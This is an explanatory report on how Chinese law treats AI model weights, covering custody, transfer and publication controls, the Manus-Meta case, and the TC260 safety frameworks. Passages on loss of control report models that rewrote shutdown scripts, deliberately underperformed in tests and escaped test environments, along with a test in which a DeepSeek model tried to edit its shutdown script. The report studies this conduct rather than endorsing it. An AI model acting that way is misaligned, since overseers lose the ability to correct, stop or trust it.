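# How Chinese cybersecurity, data security, state secrets and export control law applies to AI model weights

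## Model weights and the Chinese laws that might cover them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights in many steps to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of these fragments until the probabilities fit real text well. The program that does the multiplication is short and often public, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the weights. The developer stores them as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

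China has no general AI statute governing who may hold, move or publish model weights. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, has published no official draft. Developers in China therefore have to look for their duties in four broader bodies of law: cybersecurity, data security, state secrets and technology exports. Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Data Security Law mentions model weights.

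### Weights, checkpoints and hosted access

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Two bytes is common, and many developers reduce that to one or less. A small model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A large model with 700 billion weights at one byte each takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a connection of one gigabit per second in roughly an hour and a half. Training such a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, but someone can copy it in an afternoon with no loss of quality.

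Someone could also copy earlier versions of the weights. During training, developers regularly save copies called checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not destroy the whole run. A checkpoint used to restart training also holds the training program's running records and can be several times the size of the finished weights. A late checkpoint may perform almost as well as the released model, but a rule that covered only the final file would leave it unprotected.

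Most people use a model through hosted access, without having its weights. They use an app or website, or connect their own software through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's machines run the model. The provider can log what users ask, refuse some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved and outside the provider's control, train it further (for instance, to remove its refusals) and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall them. With open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download, every user can be a holder. A business customer that installs a model on its own servers under contract falls between hosted access and open weights.

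The distinction between holding a model's weights and having hosted access to the model already matters to Chinese regulators. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (the "October 2026 draft"). 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua how a commerce ministry spokesperson would apply the draft. The controls would cover restricted technology that moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would therefore be covered, but serving the same model to foreigners through an API, app or web page would not, a contrast that AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also noted. This rule follows the distinction between holding and hosted access closely but not exactly, because the ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's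 own device, even though they put weights in the user's hands.

### Custody, transfer and publication

A law could ask a developer for quite different things with respect to its weights, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A custody duty is a duty to protect a developer's stored weights from theft, leakage or tampering. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a duty of this kind. It requires network operators to keep out unauthorised users and prevent network data from being leaked, stolen or altered, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The required measures include named responsible staff, encryption, backups, and logs kept for at least six months.

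A transfer control limits sending, licensing or selling weights to someone outside China. CSET's translators note that the Chinese term for "outside" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, so a copy on a Hong Kong server has legally left the territory. A transfer can also happen without moving a file. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that contains the October 2026 draft, lists the exports that firms must register. They include the sale of a technology, a licence to use it abroad, and a change of its owner or actual controller to a party outside the mainland. On that wording, a foreign buyer could trigger the rule by acquiring the company, even if the weights stayed on the same disks.

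A publication control limits the release of weights to the public, including the public at home.

A developer can meet one of these demands and breach another. If it guards its weights well and then licenses them to a customer in Singapore, it would satisfy a custody duty but might breach a transfer control. Leaving the weights on an unprotected server in Shanghai would breach the custody duty even if the developer never sent them to anyone. A custody duty does not by itself stop a company from publishing its own weights, because the owner's deliberate release is neither a leak nor a theft.

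Anything published on the open internet is also available abroad, so a transfer control with no exception for open release would in effect control publication too. The Chinese ministries have evidently recognised this. According to the spokesperson whom 谢 and 黄 quote, the draft would treat open-sourcing AI technology as an export that qualifies for an automatic licence, which officials issue more or less on filing. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls.

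### What binds and what does not

Chinese rules on technology come from many bodies, and English-language coverage often gives a binding statute and a professor's suggestion the same weight. National laws, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank highest and bind companies, individuals and ministries.

The State Council, China's cabinet, adds detail to laws by issuing administrative regulations. These bind companies too, but may not contradict a law. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the regulations on network data security, took effect on 1 January 2025 and cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as its basis. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) describes another set of regulations, whose 74 articles add detail to the state secrets law.

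Ministries issue measures, lists and notices within their own fields. These bind the companies concerned if a law or regulation gives the ministry the power to issue them. The export control list that matters most for weights is one of these documents. According to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the list is based on Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which lets the ministry draw up and adjust it together with other departments. Although the list ranks below a statute, an exporter that ignores it breaches the Foreign Trade Law.

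Outsiders most often misunderstand the legal force of technical standards. Mandatory national standards are binding, and Articles 11 and 24 of the Cybersecurity Law require network operators and suppliers to meet them. Recommended standards, which have a "T" in their numbers, create no duty by themselves, but they can become binding when a binding rule or a contract refers to them. Regulators may also use them to judge whether a company took adequate care. *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) describes three "T" standards on industrial data and advises companies to follow the standards that apply to them. This is sound advice from a law firm, but it does not make the recommended standards legally binding.

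Drafts bind nobody until the issuing body adopts them. Announcement No. 48 combines a draft with an obligation already in force. The proposed list was open for comment until 15 November 2026, but since 16 October exporters have had to register before exporting any technology on it. Expert proposals have no legal force at any stage. Legal 500 mentions several, including the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The Model Law is useful mainly as a guide to what scholars close to the process would like.

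### Who enforces the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates work under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. It also runs the security assessments that certain data must pass before leaving the country. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC has set up a new Data Security Division with enforcement tasks, and they expect more cases as a result. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, oversees the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), China's mandatory system for grading computer systems from level 1 to level 5 and securing them accordingly. Regulators for sectors such as telecommunications and finance supervise data in their own industries.

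The National Administration of State Secrets Protection administers the state secrets regime. It attributed the latest revision of the state secrets law to the growing difficulty of managing secrets as digital technology spreads (China Daily, *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks*, 2024). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) jointly issue the export list. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, matters because it shapes industrial policy and houses the office that screens foreign investment, though it administers none of the four regimes.

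### The four regimes

The export list's full name is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue). Prohibited technologies may not leave China, and restricted ones need a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* describes the Catalogue as one of the three main documents of Chinese export control, along with two lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

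Some of the laws in the table below are older than their current wording. The legislature enacted the State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024, and WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the last revision kept the original definition of a secret. The Foreign Trade Law took effect in 1994 (CGTN, 2025), and lawmakers passed its latest revision in December 2025. NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* listed no amendment to that law as of February 2026. The table also uses two legal grades of data: important data, whose leakage or misuse may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety, and core data, the grade above it.

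| Regime | In force and last revised | What triggers it | Lead agency | Demands it could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, with the MLPS | In force 1 June 2017; amended text since 1 January 2026 | Owning or managing a network in mainland China, or providing services through one | CAC for coordination; MPS for the MLPS | Custody duty; transfer control on important data that operators of critical information infrastructure hold |
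| Data Security Law | In force 1 September 2021; no amendment as of February 2026 | Handling data in mainland China, with stricter duties for important and core data | CAC for coordination, with sector regulators and the police | Custody duty; transfer control on important data and on data subject to export control |
| State Secrets Law | Enacted 1988; current text since 1 May 2024 | Classification of a matter as secret through the legal procedure | National Administration of State Secrets Protection | Custody duty, transfer control and publication control |
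| Technology export rules: Foreign Trade Law, State Council regulations, Catalogue | Foreign Trade Law in force 1994, current text since 1 March 2026; Catalogue last revised July 2025 | Moving a listed technology out of mainland China | MOFCOM, with MOST | Transfer control; in effect a publication control where open release counts as export |

Critical information infrastructure, in the first row, means systems that the state designates as vital and places under extra security duties. Most developers can presumably ignore the state secrets row day to day. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes the statute as mainly affecting government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets. But the statute is the only one of the four that could plainly forbid publication itself, because Article 2, as translated in LexisNexis' *Law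 of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, defines a secret as something that only a limited number of people may know for a given period.

One weight file could fall under several of the regimes in the table at once, and clearance under one would not excuse a breach of another. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation from a Stanford University project, Article 27 builds the duty to protect data on the MLPS, Article 25 provides for export controls on some data, and Article 53 refers anything involving state secrets to the secrecy statute. Both the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave military systems and data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

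### Two questions and three views

What follows addresses whether these laws cover model weights, given that their drafters mostly had other things in mind, and if so, for what purpose.

The second question, about purpose, is hard to answer from the statutes' stated aims. Article 1 of the Data Security Law refers to safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. Wei's (2025) comparison chart in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* shows that lawmakers added the same phrase to Article 1 of the Foreign Trade Law. This aim is so broad that it could justify keeping weights in China, limiting their spread or giving them away. The purpose therefore has to be inferred from narrower evidence, such as what a rule exempts and how officials use their discretion.

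Coverage of the October 2026 draft on the day of its release already contained the language of three competing views:

- Weights are national and commercial assets that should stay in Chinese hands, a view close to that of the analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) who spoke of preventing an outflow of core technologies.
- Weights are a proliferation hazard, dangerous because their spread lets more actors do serious harm, which fits the commerce ministry's warning about "improper proliferation" of technology in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).
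- Weights are goods to give away, because China gains more from wide use of its models than from withholding them, and the ministry's promise of near-immediate licences for open-sourcing points in this direction.

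## The view that weights are national and commercial assets to keep in Chinese hands

Proponents of keeping weights in Chinese hands argue that building a model takes substantial computing power and the time of a few very good engineers. A foreign competitor that obtained the weights would have the finished model without that expense and could continue training it. American chip export controls make the loss worse, because a Chinese developer will struggle to buy the computing power for another attempt. Proponents worry mainly about a rival company, most likely an American one, acquiring Chinese work, and much less about what ordinary users might do with the model.

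The most forceful statements of this view are mostly about a company, Manus, rather than about weights. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, described Meta's purchase of Manus in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) as a transfer of "core Chinese technological assets" that could have made the United States more competitive at China's expense. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, argues that founders in China build their products with the help of the country's vast data, cheap electricity, convenient infrastructure and relatively inexpensive engineers. If they can then change the company's address and sell it to an American giant, the analysis argues, China loses the product just as it starts to work. It adds that the buyer may not want the product, since some companies buy others to remove a future competitor.

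Other commentators see this as a question of sovereignty. Asia Times quotes a Guangdong business columnist, writing as "Shengchandui", who called the Manus sale a form of "technology smuggling" and argued that a technology's place of origin determines who has jurisdiction over it. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, 荣 (2026) wrote after the October 2026 draft that Chinese AI governance had entered a phase of "technological sovereignty first". The article then examined which technologies now counted as "national core assets" under the draft. That is a journalist's phrase, not a legal grade like "important data", but it shows how a mainstream Chinese magazine understood the policy.

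The argument is stronger for companies than for weight files. China loses a team of engineers if Meta hires them, but a Chinese developer whose weights Meta copies still has the original and loses only exclusive access. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest for those that no outsider has yet, including unreleased models and late checkpoints, and weak for weights already on the internet.

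### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with several steps, such as screening job applications. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, developed the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company in about 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. That spring they raised US$75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark.

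In June and July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, whom it relocated, according to Chinese media reports summarised by Asia Times. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked visitors from China from its website. Such moves are common and are nicknamed "Singapore washing". Companies make them partly because American rules bar US funds from investing in China's AI sector.

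On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press estimated the price at US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion, which neither company confirmed. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess the deal against the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border mergers. On 27 April the NDRC's investment screening office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, described the NDRC's announcement as a "one-line statement".

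China's legal basis for stopping an American company from buying a Singaporean one is not obvious, but Chambers reconstructs it from two provisions. The Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and Article 4 of the security review measures covers deals that give a foreign investor actual control of a business in key technologies or important information technology. Kenneth Zhou explains that an investor can have control without a majority stake if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, personnel, finance or technology. The office also referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in the Singapore company, which suggests that it was looking at the technology and the team together, wherever their legal owner was registered.

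Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said in a commentary that the parties should have reported the deal themselves and did not, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". The Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so no court will settle this disagreement.

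The office published no reasons for its decision. The technology export rules and the data laws were on the commerce ministry's January list, but Chambers found no public finding that Manus had broken any of them. The view that the decision protected a national asset therefore rests on the fairly consistent comments of lawyers and state-affiliated commentators. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) read the decision as a defence of "national technological sovereignty". Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* linked the decision's timing to an international AI competition at a "white-hot stage", and argued that the company's algorithms, data and talent all came from China.

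Weights were not on that list of assets, and they may not have mattered much in Manus's case. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's trade academy, told CCTV that the product worked out what a user wanted, broke the job into parts and assigned them to different large language models. On that description, much of its ability came from other companies' weights. A researcher at a state-affiliated institute spoke of "model training" shifting to Singapore, so Manus may also have had weights of its own, but nobody presented them as the reason for the ban.

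The decision still matters to developers whose main asset is a weight file. According to the commentary in Geopolitechs, officials used the investment review because it assesses a whole transaction, whereas export controls and data rules each target one element of it. A foreign company that bought a Chinese model developer would also acquire its weights. The office could prohibit that purchase without deciding whether weights count as data or appear on an export list.

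Undoing the deal took months. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and that some might lose data in the separation. The founders were back in charge by September, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the ownership as unresolved, with talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

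Chambers doubts that anyone can fully reverse the acquisition of an AI business, since shares can be returned but shared data and merged teams are harder to separate. Weights would be even harder to recover, because a buyer could return the company and keep a copy of its model, and Chinese officials would have no reliable way of finding out. Anyone who regards weights as assets therefore has good reason to want controls that apply before a sale.

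### Controls on shares and staff

Beijing added such controls within weeks, although they apply mainly to deals and people. The State Council's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Euronews' *New trade secret rules* (2026) described them as tightening control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data and national security. 荣 sees them as a direct response to the Manus manoeuvre. The rules govern what companies do, and in particular keep hold of the "bodies and equity" of Chinese AI firms, while the export Catalogue defines which technologies count as core assets.

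The rules mainly cover shares and people, but they probably also cover weights when a Chinese company contributes them as an investment abroad. Chambers notes that even under the older outbound investment measures, a mainland company that contributed technology or intellectual property to the Singapore business could have needed to go through official procedures. A developer that contributed its weights to a new Singapore subsidiary would presumably face the same question now. If it stayed in Hangzhou and uploaded the weights to a public website, investment rules like these would not apply, because it would not be making an investment.

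The reported travel limits apply only to people. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that professionals doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Reports about the founders of Manus are also uncertain. Asia Times wrote that two of them were reportedly barred from leaving China in late March, but Chambers points out that the underlying Wall Street Journal report described guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

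If the reports are right, the travel limits make sense on the asset view, because someone who has trained a leading model knows which approaches failed and can help a new employer build a better model without taking any files. But a travel limit doesn't stop a colleague from sending the weights abroad over the internet. The trade secret rules of June 2026, which cover confidential algorithms, data and computer programs, apply more directly to the files, but they protect the owner's secrets from other people and don't stop the owner from selling or publishing them.

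### The consultations of June and July 2026

Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters on 7 July, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, that the authorities had spent the past month meeting leading technology firms about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times carried her report under the same title and named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, Zhipu's international brand, as participants. The commerce ministry led the meetings and NDRC officials attended.

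The Reuters account rests on three anonymous sources. Two said that the proposed limits covered both closed models and more open ones. Only one mentioned new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and a proposal to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Two said that officials were still discussing the scope, and that the limits might apply only to future models. The ministries and the companies did not respond to Reuters. The report also called advanced AI a "critical national asset". That phrase has become a popular summary of Beijing's position, but it is Reuters' wording, not an official's.

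On 21 July, a Financial Times article by Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow explicitly brought model weights into the discussion. Its headline, as the Hoover Institution lists it, concerned "ways to stop west acquiring its advanced technologies and star start-ups". According to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports*, the ministry had spoken with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of key training data overseas and the downloading of model weights by foreign users. The sources were two people involved in the discussions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

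Officials were also considering tighter control of foreign acquisitions in strategic fields such as AI agents, partly to close what they saw as the loophole that had let Meta buy Manus, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*. Foreign customers would have kept hosted access. One would expect this from a government worried about losing an asset, because hosting lets a company earn money from foreign users without giving them the files.

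Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing also wanted the kind of influence over the release of powerful models that Washington had acquired. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. The officials in Beijing were also worried about what one of those models, Mythos, could do to Chinese software. The reports do not show how much of Beijing's interest in controls came from fear of dangerous models and how much from fear of losing valuable ones.

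TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for Chinese developers to win users abroad. The argument has some force, though these firms have an obvious interest in making it. Many foreign businesses choose Chinese models because they can download them, run them cheaply on their own machines and adapt them, which the flagship American models do not allow. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said that a permanent ban on exporting open models would mean "ceding the most momentum China has ever gained".

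The Financial Times had reported that any new measures might appear in the next revision of the Catalogue, and the October 2026 draft listed AI models. AsiaOne described the draft as the latest attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing regards as vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. But the ministry did not adopt a general ban on foreign downloads.

### Why guard an asset and let it go free?

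Chinese developers regularly give their model weights away, which a government that regarded weights as precious national property would be unlikely to allow. Since DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model in January 2025, observers have predicted that Chinese developers would be forced to become less open, but Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases had continued as of August 2026.

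One of those releases is especially hard to reconcile with the asset view. On 27 July 2026, six days after the Financial Times article on limiting downloads, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places the model within one generation of the American frontier. Xi Jinping had called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai ten days before the release. Meta could have downloaded K3, one of China's best models, for free in August, while Manus was separating from Meta on Beijing's orders.

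The best reply in defense of the asset view is that the valuable asset is the ability to produce the next model, which lies in the company, its staff, its training data and its unreleased work. A published model loses much of its commercial value once a better one appears, so Beijing can tolerate its release while refusing to let a foreign company acquire the team that made it. This explains the Manus decision and the reported travel limits fairly well, and it fits the reports that officials were thinking about unreleased models and training data.

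They can also reply that the regulators were late. Schaefer argues that before Manus, Chinese regulators had not had to consider how to control the outflow of leading technology, because China had produced little of it. On this account, the open releases reflect a lack of regulatory tools as much as a decision to allow them. In July she guessed that Beijing would create a delay in which foreigners could use a new model through hosted access immediately but get its weights only after a security assessment or a licence. The state would then keep control of the weights while they were worth most. Moonshot waited eleven days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, though nothing suggests that a regulator had asked it to.

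Some would add that giving weights away can be profitable if foreign users then pay for Chinese services around the model, but those who argue this come close to conceding that weights should be published.

The first reply is more convincing, but it concedes much of the case for keeping weights in Chinese hands. If the real asset is the team and its next model, published weights don't need to be kept there, and unpublished ones need protection only until the developer chooses to release them. The second reply depends on Beijing using its new tools to hold back strong weights, but the October draft suggests otherwise. As 荣 notes, its controls exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release, and the ministry has promised simplified licensing for new releases. So far, the government has defended the ownership of Chinese AI companies much more firmly than exclusive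 possession of their models.

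## The view that weights are dangerous if they spread

If the worry is what people could do with a model, it matters much less who owns it. Weights that help someone break into a hospital's network are equally dangerous whether that person stole them or bought them. People who hold this view want to limit publication as well as sales. The same reasoning applies inside China, where criminals can download a public file as easily as criminals abroad can.

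### Why a release is hard to undo

Nobody can take back weights once they are published. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this problem at a May 2026 roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

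Publication also removes safeguards. Developers usually train a hosted model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters on their own machines to check what users ask and what the model answers. Downloaded weights keep the trained refusals but don't include the filters, and removing the refusals usually takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. If someone then discovers a flaw, the developer can quickly fix the hosted version for everyone but cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

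DeepSeek, which is known for its open weights, accepts much of this. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the company published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 acknowledging that it has less control over how a model is used once the weights are released, and that its server-side safeguards do not come with them. Before it publishes any model, it will therefore test the model without those safeguards. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek's admission is stronger evidence than a professor's because the company has a commercial interest in playing these dangers down.

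Stolen weights raise the same problem, and theft can make it worse. A thief might take an early checkpoint, saved before the developer trained the model to refuse requests, and would then have no safeguards to remove.

The last step in the argument is that capable models let people carry out attacks that they could not have managed alone. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes attackers who launch complex cyberattacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, and who might even build and share autonomous cyber weapons. DeepSeek's policy extends the point to biological attacks, where a model could help design a weapon. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because a model can write a complete program that breaks into computers, whereas someone with good instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials,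 equipment and practical skill.

Open weights help defenders too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's policy as favouring release partly because security teams can run a model on their own machines and outsiders can build safety tools with it. But defenders have to find and fix flaws across thousands of systems, many of them old, while an attacker needs only one flaw they missed. The defensive benefit is harder to see for biological weapons.

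### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 sets out official thinking on these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The committee wrote the latest version with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already covered most of the subject. It listed the theft of model parameters (weights) as a risk, but the harms it attached to theft were mainly the owner's losses from infringed intellectual property, leaked business secrets and unreliable output. It warned elsewhere that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but did not point out that a thief might use stolen parameters for this.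 It treated loss of control, in which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, as a future possibility.

Version 1.0's guidelines also advised developers to protect the training environment with proper network configuration and data encryption. This came close to a recommendation to secure weights, since it would make checkpoints harder to steal, but the line does not mention checkpoints.

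Open models became a much larger concern in version 2.0, published in September 2025. Its preface noted that developers had open-sourced efficient, lightweight models and so "strongly lowered the barrier" to deploying AI, in China Daily's translation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, said TC260 was responding partly to the worldwide spread of open-source models. The new version also put more emphasis on loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap".

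Version 2.0 introduced a five-level scheme for grading risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* counts among the main changes. Version 3.0 keeps the idea of grading and names three factors to consider: the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. It does not include whether the weights are public. An official who applied only these factors would give the same grade to a hosted model and a downloadable one of equal ability and reach, although the downloadable one is much harder to control.

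The framework's clearest passage on open weights is in version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026. It states that users might remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. The preceding sentence criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, which outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust. TC260 evidently sees different faults in each kind of model, and does not conclude that closed ones are safer.

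Version 3.0 warns that defects in chips, computing platforms and the networks between them could allow someone to steal weights, alter a model or hijack a training run. It adds that attackers may tamper with weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that they can exploit later. TC260 also notes that sensitive information from the training data can be hidden in a model's parameters and leak from them. The passage on stolen weights again focuses on the security of the developer's systems and does not discuss what a thief might do with a working copy.

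The new version discusses loss of control more concretely than before. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond what humans can foresee or control.

All three versions are guidance. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes the first as non-binding, and *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears) calls the second non-binding too. The third creates no legal duties either. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), it asks companies to build safety into every step from design to retirement, and this would reasonably include how they store weights. But TC260 could not fine a developer that ignored this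 advice.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority, and preventing risks as the starting point and end goal of governance. TC260 did not write the framework mainly to restrict anyone, and these principles include no statement that dangerous weights must stay private.

### Official warnings and test results

Official concern about the most extreme risks was patchy until recently. A guide to AI emergencies that TC260 published a week after version 2.0 did not explicitly address them, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the government's arms control white paper of late 2025 flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not mention AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks. The same issue also describes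 a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it was unlikely to happen soon.

Chinese leaders gave the subject more attention in 2026. In July, Xi Jinping called for monitoring and emergency response systems that would keep AI "always under human control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by 10 September the CAC, which helped shape the framework, had warned about both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. These are two of the dangers that worry people most about open weights. The warning doesn't oblige developers to do anything, but it makes the next rule easier to predict.

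The most systematic Chinese evidence on whether models are becoming more dangerous comes from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia AI tests leading models for dangerous abilities and safe behaviour, and combines the scores into a risk index. A model's index rises if its safety doesn't keep pace with its capabilities. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

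The size of a rise in an index depends on how the testers weight and scale their scores, so a severalfold rise does not mean that an attack has become several times more likely. The index may also understate the danger of open weights, because part of a model's good score comes from refusals, which anyone who has the weights can remove. Scores for dangerous ability are a better guide to the danger of these models.

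A later Concordia AI test, in November 2026, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. A person who downloads the weights does not get those guardrails. The test covered one model in an artificial setting, and a program that edits a script during a test has not escaped anyone's control. Even so, a developer that tested only its hosted version would have badly underestimated how often the published one tries this.

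Misuse testing also has gaps. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media in September 2026 that China still needed regular professional testing, both of safety guardrails and for backdoors in open-source components.

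### Proposals to hold some weights back

Several Chinese scholars want the state to sort models by risk and decide which weights developers may publish. They include Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law.

Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, presented the most developed scheme at the May 2026 court roundtable. It has three tiers:

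- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file details with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier open-source technology would need a security assessment and would face real export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only in a limited way within a strictly controlled group.

Chen's words do not make clear whether a model would count as "strategic" because it is dangerous or because it is valuable. The use of export controls for the middle tier suggests at least some concern with foreigners obtaining Chinese work, since someone who cared only about danger would have little reason to treat a download in Singapore more strictly than one in Shenzhen. The top tier fits the hazard view better because it would also limit publication within China.

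Huang Li's proposal concerns only danger. In research supported by the National Social Science Fund, Huang calls for a negative list of things developers may not do. It would bar them from publishing a model's weights if someone could use them to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

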